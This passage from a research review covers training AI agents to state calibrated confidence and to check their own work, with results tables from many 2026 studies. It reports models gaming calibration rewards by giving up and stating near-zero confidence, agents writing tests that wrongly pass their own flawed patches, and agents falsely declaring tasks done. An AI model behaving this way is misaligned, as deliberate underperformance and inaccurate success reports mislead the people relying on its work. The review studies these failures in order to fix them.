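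where *β*₁ and *β*₂ are positive weights. Under RLCR, a correct answer stated with 0% confidence earns the same as a wrong one stated with 0% confidence. Here the correct answer always earns at least 1 more. The table shows results on Natural Questions.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
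| | RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| | One-third penalty | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.677 |
| | Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 45.7% | 0.452 | 0.438 | 0.634 |
| | RLCR | 28.5% | 0.115 | 0.120 | 0.918 |
| | One-third penalty | 44.2% | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.718 |
| | Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 61.1% | 0.363 | 0.367 | 0.563 |
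| | RLCR | 65.2% | 0.221 | 0.242 | 0.693 |
| | One-third penalty | 67.7% | 0.281 | 0.293 | 0.629 |
| | Margin-separated | 69.3% | 0.238 | 0.255 | 0.637 |

RLCR cut the smallest model's accuracy almost in half. The model's failures also became easy to recognize (AUROC 0.94), probably because it had stopped trying on many questions and stated a confidence near zero for them. The largest model became more accurate on this benchmark, but its accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 40.7% to 24.4%.

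Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, although under RLCR an honest attempt with any chance of success earns more than a deliberate failure. But the advantage is tiny when success is unlikely. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to a reward for correctness but only 0.03 to RLCR's reward, since 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03. An agent that usually fails early in training may therefore learn to state 0% confidence long before it learns to search well. This would also explain why Damani and colleagues, whose model got most of its training questions right, saw almost no loss in accuracy.

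If *β*₁ and *β*₂ both equal *β*, the margin-separated reward is the correctness reward plus *β* times RLCR's reward. This is equivalent to RLCR with the Brier penalty's weight reduced to *β*/(1 + *β*) and the total reward scaled up. With unequal weights, the reward would no longer be proper, because the agent would do best by overstating or understating its confidence.

The search agents also seem to have learned to give something closer to a yes-or-no verdict than a probability. ECE and the Brier score are nearly identical in most rows of the table, as they must be when an agent nearly always states 0% or 100%. With the margin-separated reward, all three models had worse Brier scores on Natural Questions than if they had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question.

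### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. Updates that improve accuracy can raise average confidence, but an overconfident model has to lower its average confidence to become calibrated. Combining both goals in one reward makes them interfere.

Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization, has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. Correctness determines the advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward determines the advantage for the confidence tokens. That reward is minus the absolute difference between the confidence and a target, which is a weighted average of the attempt's own result and its group's success rate. If two of the eight attempts in a group succeed and the weights are equal,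 the target is 62.5% for the successful attempts and 12.5% for the failed ones.

Using the group's success rate makes the target less noisy, but this reward is still not proper. In the example, a model that can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones would maximize its expected reward by always stating 12.5%, although its true chance of success is 25%.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math problems and tested it on five math benchmarks. With separate rewards, average ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR and 0.372 for training on correctness alone. Average accuracy was 60.8% with separate rewards, 56.5% with RLCR, and 57.4% with training on correctness alone. The accuracy difference from RLCR was largest on the 2024 AIME (41.6% versus 32.8%), but that test has 30 problems, so the difference is fewer than three problems on average.

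When they removed only the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. Another version used only the group's success rate as the target, so every attempt at a problem had the same target. It still reached an AUROC of about 0.85 on the 2024 AIME and 0.84 on the 2025 AIME. A model can evidently score well on these tests by learning which problems are hard for it, without judging individual attempts.

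### CREDO

According to Fan and colleagues, the remaining problem is that models choose their confidence by sampling a number as text. In their tests, these numbers still clustered on a few values after training that rewarded calibration. Sampling also means that training can't adjust the stated value directly and can only make whole statements such as "90%" more or less likely.

Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, *H* and *L*, and calculates confidence from the probabilities the model gives them at the end of its output:

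confidence = P(*H*) / (P(*H*) + P(*L*)).

This value can vary continuously, so training can reduce its squared error directly, using the same kind of mixed target as Ma and colleagues. CREDO also uses confidence to improve the answers, by giving an attempt more weight in training when its result is far from the model's confidence, such as when an attempt the model had rated at 20% succeeds. Zhang and colleagues similarly change an attempt's weight when its outcome differs from the model's prediction.

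The next table shows averages over seven sets of math problems, again with Qwen3-8B. The CREDO row comes from a single run, while the other rows are averages of three runs.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.204 | 0.775 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.171 | 0.831 |
| Separate rewards | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.198 | 0.848 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.933 |

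CREDO was best on every measure, and Fan and colleagues report that it kept its calibration advantage when they tested math-trained models on code and code-trained models on math. The extra weight on surprising results seems to account for much of its gain in accuracy, because a run without that weight reached only 72.1%.

The comparison also raises doubts about the ranking of the methods. Here, separate rewards produced a slightly higher ECE than training on correctness alone, whereas Ma and colleagues found that they produced an ECE about two-thirds lower with the same base model. Developers of a new method often run the competing methods themselves, and small differences in settings could change the ranking.

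Sampling a single confidence value accounted for part of the correctness-only model's weaker discrimination between successes and failures. When Fan and colleagues instead averaged the confidence values the model might have stated, its AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864, without any training on confidence. Its ECE hardly changed, and the values were still too high.

CREDO's confidence comes from the two token probabilities, not from a statement in the model's own words, so a user can see it only if the software around the model reads those probabilities and displays the result.

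### What a model learns from this training

A model trained to predict its success could learn to recognize its mistakes, or it could learn a simpler signal that usually goes along with success. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer tried to distinguish these two possibilities in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), using ten small models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out their reasoning.

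The researchers trained each model, together with a probe on its hidden states, to predict before answering what probability the model would give the correct option. They call this probability the model's accuracy on the question. They then compared the predictions with accuracy and with consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log(number of options),

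where *H* is the entropy of those probabilities. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain to choose one of them, right or wrong. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on the question is 1%, but its consistency is about 0.88.

On test topics not covered in training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that untrained models stated. Part of this difference could come from measuring the trained models' confidence with a probe instead of asking them to state a number. The training worked, but what the models learned depended on the questions.

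On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence after training correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test topics were less similar, it correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model gave high confidence estimates on many medical questions that it reliably got wrong. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

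Yax and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested models on entirely different subjects. After training on arithmetic, the models' confidence followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions, but it followed consistency on science and medicine questions. The further a question was from the training data, the closer confidence came to consistency. Confidence also began to follow consistency earlier in training than it followed accuracy, which suggests that consistency is the easier signal to learn.

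A model can measure how settled it is on an answer for any question, but it needs questions with known outcomes to learn how often such answers are correct. This would explain why RLCR's calibration was so much better on HotpotQA than on other questions. It also fits Hathidara's agent, which trained on many similar tasks and learned to recognize the ones it usually failed.

Yax and colleagues did not test agents, and their models could no longer answer questions after the training. The same pattern may therefore not hold for an agent that learns to act and state its confidence together. If it does, this kind of training would help little with an agent that makes the same mistake every time on an unfamiliar task, such as opening the outdated sales spreadsheet.

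## Training experiments that teach agents to check their work

An agent that always opens an outdated sales spreadsheet instead of the current one may show no uncertainty about its choice, but it could find the mistake by comparing the two files' dates. Several research groups have therefore trained agents to check their work better rather than to state more accurate probabilities of success.

An agent's checks can be unreliable because the agent designs them itself. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may fix the function for ordinary lists and then write a test that uses only an ordinary list. The test passes, and the agent wrongly concludes that it has solved the task. More tests may not help, because the agent can base all of them on the same misreading of the task.

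In one of their real cases, from Django, the task required an error whenever an argument called `real_apps` had the wrong type. The agent's patch (its proposed change to the code) checked the type only if the argument was not empty, so an empty list got through. A test from a separate agent revealed the mistake, and the first agent fixed it by changing one condition.

### A separate agent to write the test

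ExecCritic divides the work between two agents, both based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

1. A test agent reads the task and the original code and writes a test, without seeing any attempted fix.
2. The harness runs the test on the original code. The test must run properly and fail, since the bug is still there. The test agent has five tries, and if none works, the repair agent's first patch goes straight to the grader.
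3. The harness freezes the test. The repair agent writes a patch and can't change the test.
4. The harness runs the test on a fresh copy of the code with the patch applied. If the test passes, the harness submits the patch. If it fails, the repair agent sees the output and can revise the patch up to five times, or submit it anyway if it thinks the test is wrong.

Freezing the test keeps the repair agent from lowering its standard while it works, as Kimi K3 did when it compared two different video frames. Both agents could still misread the task in the same way.

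A test can fail on the original code and still be wrong, for example because it demands something the task never asked for. During training, the researchers therefore also run each test on the reference solution and on up to eight patches whose grades they know. They measure how well the test sorts these patches by

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches that pass + share of wrong patches that fail).

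The test agent's reward depends on all these results, which it never sees:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test | −0.2 |
| Passes on the original code or fails on the reference solution | 0 |
| Right on both, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right on both, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Right on both, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

Suppose four of the eight patches are correct and four are wrong. A test that passes all four correct patches and fails three of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.875 and receives a reward of 0.5. A test that fails everything receives no reward, because it also fails the reference solution.

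The repair agent trains separately, with feedback from one of the grader's tests. It receives a reward of 1.5 if its first patch passes that test and the full grader, 1.0 if a revised patch does, and at most 0.2 otherwise. The higher reward for first-patch success discourages it from submitting careless first patches and relying on the feedback.

### When tests do harm

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each combination solved, averaged over three repair runs.

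| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The grader's own tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained agent made the results worse. The loss must have come from failed tests that led the repair agent to break correct patches more often than it fixed wrong ones. Tests that wrongly passed a patch can't have caused it, because the harness then submits the same first patch it would have submitted without a test.

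Only 22.2% of the untrained agent's tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference solution. Imitating 5,000 runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised this to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8% without this training. Although trained only on Python, the trained agent reached 66.7% in Rust and 58.3% in C++, but only 26.1% in C and 2.4% in Java.

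The trained pair's solve rate was 11.4 points higher than that of the untrained repair agent alone. About 7 of those points come from better first patches and the other 4.3 from the tests. The pair also used more computation, because the test agent makes a full run of its own and the 120 repair runs that needed revision took an average of 13 extra turns. Tao and colleagues don't compare systems with equal computation, so several independent attempts using the same amount might have done as well.

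A good test can also cover too little. With GPT-5.6 in both roles, the tests added 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.7 on SWE-bench Pro, where the grader's tests would have added 11.8. The test agent targets a single behavior, while the typical Pro task has three hidden tests for the requested behavior, compared with one in Verified. Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, since hidden tests sometimes require details that the task description leaves out.

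### Rewarding one agent for its patch and its test

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) have one agent write both the patch and the test. They first asked an untrained agent to audit its submitted patches up to three times. It changed no code in 78% to 85% of the audits and solved 36.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.8% for a single attempt without audits.

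A change to the harness worked better. It runs the agent's test twice, once with the patch and once without it. If the test passes both times, it does not detect the bug, and the harness gives the patch no credit. A search procedure built on this comparison solved 52.8% of the tasks, while eight ordinary attempts solved 46.8% and took twice as many steps. Without the comparison, the procedure solved 47.4%.

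To train the agent itself, the researchers had Qwen3-Coder-30B imitate selected runs on 230 of the tasks and then applied GRPO, with six attempts per task. For each attempt, the harness gathers wrong patches to try the test on. Some are deliberately damaged copies of the agent's patch, with a shifted boundary or a changed condition, for instance. Others come from the other five attempts. The harness keeps only patches that the hidden tests reject, and then calculates

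test score = share of wrong patches caught + 0.5 if the test catches all of them − penalty.

The penalty is 0.5 if the test passes the agent's own patch when the patch is wrong, and 0.25 if the test fails the patch when it is correct. A crash doesn't count as catching an error. When several assertions (the individual conditions in a test) catch the same damaged patch, they split the credit, so the agent gains more by testing something new than by repeating a check.

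The total reward is 3 for a correct patch, plus the test score and up to 0.6 for good working habits. Everything except the 3 can vary by at most 2.6, so a correct patch always earns more than a wrong one, and the agent can't gain by deliberately writing a bad patch that is easy to judge. Tan and colleagues observed this kind of deliberate failure with confidence rewards.

The researchers evaluated the agent on the other 270 tasks. To measure the tests separately, they ran them on a fixed collection of patches, so a model couldn't look like a better judge merely because its patches were easier to judge.

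| Measure | Before training | After imitation | Then correctness reward only | Then full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at the first attempt | 31.9% | 35.2% | 39.6% | 43.0% |
| Correct patches that passed | 68% | 72% | 74% | 80% |
| Wrong patches that passed | 30% | 27% | 22% | 12.6% |
| Passed patches that were correct | 23.5% | 26.8% | 28.5% | 41.7% |

The last row is low because few of the patches in the collection were correct, only 10% to 12% judging from the percentages. A pass multiplied the odds that a patch was correct by about 2.3 before training and 6.3 after it. If half the patches had been correct, 69% of those that passed would have been correct before training and 86% after it.

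Reinforcement learning raised the median number of assertions per test from zero to 11. A test with no assertions does little more than run the code. The better tests also helped the agent solve tasks. When the researchers kept the untrained model's patches and used the trained model only to test them, the share of tasks solved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

The trained tests were best at catching the kinds of error used in their training. They rejected 91% of patches that had been deliberately damaged in familiar ways, but only 74% of wrong patches that other systems had produced in real attempts. They passed 78% of the correct patches in that second comparison, so a pass multiplied the odds that a patch was correct by only about three. An agent's own mistakes are probably more like the errors in real attempts than like deliberate damage.

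### Learning from a teacher's checks

An agent can also learn to check its work by imitating a stronger model. Usually, the weaker model (the student) copies whole runs by the stronger one (the teacher). But the teacher's first solutions contain the teacher's mistakes, and the student will have to find its own mistakes.

Luo and colleagues address this with Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), which they developed after finding that agents' checks missed many errors:

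1. The student works on a command-line task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over in the same environment, with the student's full history. An added instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any fault and check again.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the final result passes the grader, and they delete the added instruction.
4. The student trains to reproduce the teacher's part. It sees its own earlier steps as context but doesn't train to reproduce them.

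The students were three Qwen3.5 models, and the teacher was GLM-5.2. Each student trained on about 7,500 runs. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same students on complete teacher runs of the same tasks. The table shows success rates on TerminalBench 2.1, which resembles the training tasks, and on SWE-bench Verified, which does not.

| Student | Training | TerminalBench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
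|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 26.6% | 62.0% |
| | Whole teacher runs | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| | SCVD | 36.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 46.4% | 70.5% |
| | Whole teacher runs | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| | SCVD | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | 38.2% | 65.7% |
| | Whole teacher runs | 45.3% | 53.5% |
| | SCVD | 49.8% | 70.0% |

SCVD raised success on TerminalBench by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points, 4.49 to 8.61 points more than copying whole runs did. It also avoided most of the performance loss that copying whole runs caused on the unfamiliar benchmark.

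Better checking explains only part of the gain. Luo and colleagues graded the agents' first complete solutions as well as their final ones. Averaged over the three models, SCVD raised the share of correct first solutions by 5.5 points and increased the improvement from first to final solution by 7.2 points. The untrained students turned about 24% of their wrong first solutions into correct final ones, and the SCVD students about 35%, after subtracting the correct first solutions that they broke.

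The students trained on whole runs converted about 29%. SCVD beat them by an average of 7.1 points, but only 3 of those points arose after the first solution. The rest came from better first solutions, which is surprising because SCVD never trains the student on the part of the run that produces them. Practice in finding faults may teach a model to avoid them, or training on fewer of the teacher's steps may preserve more of what the student already knows.

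In a separate experiment with the 9-billion-parameter student, the teacher always did the checking, but different models wrote the first solutions. The student's success rate was 33.3% after training on its own first solutions and 29.2% after training on the teacher's. First solutions from two other Qwen models gave 31.5% and 31.8%, and results varied by four or five points between runs. The student seems to learn most from its own mistakes, though the differences are small.

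The trained student models checked more within each turn and needed fewer turns. On tasks that all versions could solve, they wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text as before training but used slightly to moderately fewer tokens in total, because they reread their history less often.

### Checking that develops without a special reward

Agents may start to check more even if developers reward only the final result. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built 5,545 training tasks by removing working features from open-source programs and asking an agent to write them again. The agent received a reward of 1 if its code passed hidden tests and 0 if it didn't. GRPO training on these tasks raised MiMo-V2.5's success rate on similar tasks from 35.0% to 44.7%.

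During training, the number of different checking commands the agent ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53 per run. It also rose on two outside benchmarks, from 0.80 to 0.96 on SWE-bench Pro and from 2.01 to 2.61 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but barely changed on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs. These figures don't measure whether the checks could have caught an error.

Ye and colleagues also compared runs on the same task at the same stage of training. The pass rate was 4.2 points higher (interval 1.8 to 6.6) in runs where the agent wrote and ran its own checks. Task difficulty can't explain this difference, but the checks may not have caused it either. An agent whose work is going well may be more likely to get far enough to have something to test.

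The experiment by Mohsin and colleagues gives a better idea of how much a correctness reward improves the checks themselves. Rewarding correctness alone reduced the share of wrong patches that passed the agent's own tests from 27% to 22%, while rewarding the tests too reduced it to 12.6%. Rewarding correctness alone probably had a weaker effect because it reinforces a check only when the check helps produce a correct result. An agent that submits a wrong patch earns the same reward whether its test exposes the error or misses it.

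### Checks on a screen

An agent that works through a graphical interface often has no test to run, so it has to decide from screenshots whether a setting changed or a file was saved.

*Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAA-GUI, a harness that adds a completion check without training the model. The agent starts by turning the task into a list of conditions that it could see on the screen, and it reviews the list at every step. When the agent declares the task done, a separate call to the same model checks the claim against the original request, the screen and the recent steps. It must reject the claim unless it finds direct evidence for every condition, including confirmation that the agent saved or sent anything it was supposed to.

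In one run, the user wanted a presentation's slide numbers in red. The agent changed one slide template and declared the task done, but the judge rejected the claim because the number was still gray and the file was unsaved. The agent then found and changed a second template. The judge rejected its next claim because the file was still unsaved, and accepted only after the agent saved it.

The check did not always help. This table compares the full harness with a version that lacks only the completion check.

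| Model and benchmark | Step limit | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 50 | 68.5% | 71.1% |
| | 100 | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 50 | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| | 100 | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WindowsAgentArena | 50 | 51.3% | 60.4% |
| | 100 | 51.3% | 61.0% |

The OSWorld differences are about ten tasks or fewer out of 361, so they could be due to chance. But the one negative result may have occurred because some runs reached the 50-step limit before the agent could satisfy the judge. On a set of 60 tasks, adding the check to a simpler version of the harness raised the average number of actions from 17 to 27 and the number of model calls from 28 to at least 89.

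False completions were still common. With the 100-step limit on OSWorld, the check reduced them from 105 to 91 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 102 to 100 for Gemini 3 Flash. Han and colleagues also report that the share of Gemini's failures ending in a false claim fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. But these percentages imply 111 failures without the check and 116 with it, so the share fell mainly because more runs failed in other ways. (Gemini's average score still rose slightly, probably because some tasks give partial credit.)

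Assuming every successful run ended in a claim of success, about 29% of Sonnet's claims were false without the check and 26% with it. Gemini's rate of false claims was about 29% with or without the check. The judge uses the same model as the agent and sees the same screen, and Han and colleagues note that a screen can look right while the file behind it is wrong.

### Training agents to recover from errors

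In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train computer-use agents to notice and repair mistakes during a task. They collect many attempts at each task and arrange them as a tree that branches where attempts diverge. One model compares a failed branch with neighboring attempts, finds the likely mistake and writes advice. An agent then restarts from the faulty state and tries to recover with that advice. Other models filter out incorrect steps, and the remaining steps become training examples.

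The researchers tested recovery by starting an agent partway through a run that had already gone wrong. They measured how often it immediately recognized the error and how often it went on to complete the task. In the comparison below, they trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 100,000 steps each time. "Reflections" are steps in which a person or agent notices and responds to an error.

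| Training data | Recognized the error | Recovered and finished | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, no reflections | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| The same, with 10% reflections on people's errors | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| The same, with 10% reflections on agents' errors | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Agents' runs, with 10% reflections on agents' errors | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

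Examples of recovery from agents' errors were far more useful than those of recovery from people's errors. This agrees with SCVD's results, although the errors in this study came from three other agents rather than from the model being trained. Bu and colleagues found that people's recorded errors were mostly simple, such as a wrong click that is immediately visible. Agents more often make planning errors that become apparent only several steps later.

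Mistakes are also harder to undo when the model takes over later. The researchers' largest model, trained on 800,000 steps, completed 49.7% of tasks when it took over right after the mistake and 33.2% when it took over five steps later.

Recognizing an error and recovering from it are different skills. GPT-5.1 recognized 34% of the errors whether it worked alone or with a second model that helped it locate items on the screen. But right after a mistake, it completed 23% of the tasks alone and 56% with the helper. The recognition rate is also an imperfect measure of judgment because the tests are built around runs with errors, so an agent that always reported an error would get a perfect score.

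Agents can learn to doubt themselves too much. Success on OSWorld was highest when reflections made up 10% of the training data. When they made up 30%, the success rate fell to 14.8%, lower than with no reflections. Even the researchers' best models sometimes wasted steps on reconsideration.

### Training the decision to stop

An agent that checks well must still decide when its evidence is good enough. VLAA-GUI leaves the model unchanged and lets a judge veto its decision to stop, so the improvement disappears when the model runs in another harness. In ExecCritic, training improves the tests and patches, but the harness ends the run automatically when a test passes, so the repair agent decides only whether to submit a patch that is still failing.

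SCVD trains the decision to stop more directly, because the teacher's part of each run includes the final declaration. When the student's solution was already correct, the teacher demonstrated how to confirm it and finish. But Luo and colleagues kept only successful runs, so every claim of success in the training data was true. The data included no examples of an agent checking its work, failing to repair it and reporting that the task was unfinished. The student may therefore learn to declare success at the end of a run even when its checks indicate a problem.

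*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trains web agents to stop when they need the user's permission. If a user asks for a flight without giving permission to buy it, the agent should fill in the form and then ask before submitting the purchase. This training doesn't teach the agent to judge whether its work is correct.

Their selection of training runs could also teach agents to report unfinished work. They count a run on a live website as correct if its process score from the Universal Verifier is at least 0.8, so a run could qualify if the agent did everything it could and then reported an obstacle.

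### Whether better checks improve calibration

These experiments mostly measure whether agents complete more tasks, and seldom whether their estimates of success become more accurate. Mohsin and colleagues come closest to measuring accuracy. If a passed test counts as a 100% estimate of success and a failed test as 0%, the AUROC of their agent's estimates rose from 0.69 before training to 0.84 after it. A probe on the agent's activations also separated correct patches from wrong ones better after reinforcement learning, so the activations may have become more informative about whether a patch is correct.

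However, their reward does not require calibrated probabilities. Suppose the agent's own patch has probability *q* of being correct. The average penalty for that patch is 0.5(1 − *q*) if the agent's test passes it and 0.25*q* if the test fails it, so passing it gives the lower penalty when *q* is above two-thirds. The penalty therefore encourages the agent to judge whether *q* is above two-thirds, but not to distinguish a 70% chance from a 99% chance.

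More checking can also change an agent's confidence without improving its judgment. The bug-finding prompt, for example, lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for both good and bad work. Even the result of a much better check has to be interpreted according to how hard the task is. Suppose an agent's tests are as accurate as those of Mohsin and colleagues' agent, and it states 90% confidence whenever its patch passes its own test.

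| Patches correct before the check | Correct after a pass, untrained tests | Overconfidence | Correct after a pass, trained tests | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 21 points | 86% | 4 points |
| 10% | 20% | 70 points | 41% | 49 points |

Training this agent to test its patches better would make it nearly calibrated on tasks where half its patches are correct, without changing its stated confidence. It would still be badly overconfident on tasks where only one patch in ten is correct, unless it also learned to lower its estimate when a task is hard for it.

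## Experiments that act on the estimate

Suppose an agent can accept or decline a job that pays *r* dollars for success and costs *c* dollars for failure. If its chance of success is *p*, accepting earns *pr* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive when

*p* > *c* / (*r* + *c*).

If success pays a dollar and failure costs a dollar, the agent should accept any job that it has more than a 50% chance of completing. A rough estimate can still lead to the right choice on most jobs, but when the true chance is close to 50%, even a small error can lead to the wrong one.

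### Nine contracts in a row

In their contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each to write one Python function. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the function and learned whether it had succeeded and how much money it had made so far. The model could still see earlier contracts, and its instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

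The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that none had. They used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the tasks at each position were solvable. Accepting every contract therefore earned nothing on average. A model that accepted only the contracts for solvable tasks would have earned 50 cents per contract offered.

The models' decisions were cautious but roughly rational given their stated probabilities. For example, an agent that accepts a contract only when it states a chance of success above 80% acts as if losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. But an agent that states a 90% chance of success on a task it can't solve will lose a dollar by following its estimate. Each model's average estimate stayed above 50% through the ninth contract.

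The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts it was offered. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

The successful models improved mainly by declining more often, since their AUROC rose only slightly. In this experiment,

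average profit = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

A model that accepts 98% of the solvable tasks and 94% of the unsolvable ones earns 2 cents per contract. With a stricter cutoff, it might accept 70% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones and earn 15 cents, without ranking the tasks any better. Declining tasks at random would earn nothing, so the models that improved must already have had some ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

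In a companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) calculated what GPT-4.1 would earn if it accepted contracts according to a fixed rule. With a cutoff of 50%, it would accept every contract and earn nothing. With a cutoff of 97%, which they chose using the true outcomes, it would earn about 10 cents per contract. It couldn't earn most of the remaining 40 cents because it can't rank the tasks well enough.

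Every model could solve the solvable tasks and none could solve the others, so a model could do well just by recognizing tasks that are hard for all models. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether each model knows its own limits.

### Choosing which tasks to attempt

In selective execution, an agent attempts only tasks whose estimated chance of success is above a cutoff and leaves the rest to a person. Researchers evaluate this by lowering the cutoff and plotting the error rate among attempted tasks against the share attempted. The table gives points on that curve for an agent that would succeed on 35 of 100 tasks if it attempted them all. In the middle row, the agent gives 50 tasks an estimate of 60% and the other 50 an estimate of 10%, and both estimates are accurate.

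| Estimates | 25% attempted | 50% attempted | 75% attempted | All attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every success ranked above every failure | 0% | 30% | 53% | 65% |
| Two accurate groups | 40% | 40% | 57% | 65% |
| Same estimate for every task | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The curve depends only on how the estimates rank the tasks, so recalibration can't improve it. But choosing a sensible cutoff requires accurate probabilities. Suppose an unnoticed error in the sales report costs $60, and a human review costs $12 and catches every error. If *p* is the chance that the report is correct, skipping the review costs $60 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is less than $12 only when *p* is above 80%. An agent that states 85% when its true chance is 60% would skip the review and lose $24 on average to save $12. If reviewers caught only three-quarters of errors, the cutoff would fall to about 73%.

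Choosing which tasks to attempt can increase the number solved with a fixed amount of computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs on 500 coding tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens. Attempting the tasks in order solved 53. Ranking them by another model's success rate, divided by the average number of tokens each task used, solved about 167. Using the model's own true success rates in the ranking solved 173.

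That ranking relied on another model's results on the same tasks and on costs from the complete records, neither of which exists for a new task. An agent would have to use its own advance estimates, whose AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.64 in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. Hathidara's training method should help here, since it taught an agent to recognize tasks it would probably fail.

### Doubt that triggers reflection

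An agent can also use its confidence to decide when to reconsider an action. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) tested this without training the models. With each action, the agent states its confidence and explains any doubts, and both stay in its history. If its confidence is below a cutoff, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, it must address those doubts before acting. It works out three alternatives in parallel, adds up the confidence for each action across them, and takes the action with the highest total.

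The table shows success rates on 140 tasks in each environment.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote of six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Stated doubts kept in history, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection when in doubt, doubts not kept | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

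Most of the improvement came from reflection. On ALFWorld, the full method completed 20 of the 51 tasks that the ordinary agent had failed, and failed 5 of the 89 that the ordinary agent had completed. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the full method beat the majority vote by only seven or eight tasks in each environment.

The experiment doesn't show how much it helped to reflect specifically when the agent was unsure, because no version reflected in the same way at randomly chosen steps. In a separate comparison, raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.90 increased success from 87% to 92%, but it also increased the share of steps with reflection from 35% to 77%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from extra computation.

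Reflection often raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones. This was partly because successful runs started with high confidence, but in some failed runs the agent also found a plausible argument for a wrong plan. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation".

### Stopping runs early

Stopping a run early saves computation if the run would have failed, but loses a result if it would have succeeded. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that lets its user set what share of the runs that would have succeeded may be stopped. The monitor is a small language model that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. It raises no alarm during the first 20 steps. It was trained to predict whether the run would succeed and how many of the tests for the requested change the code currently passed.

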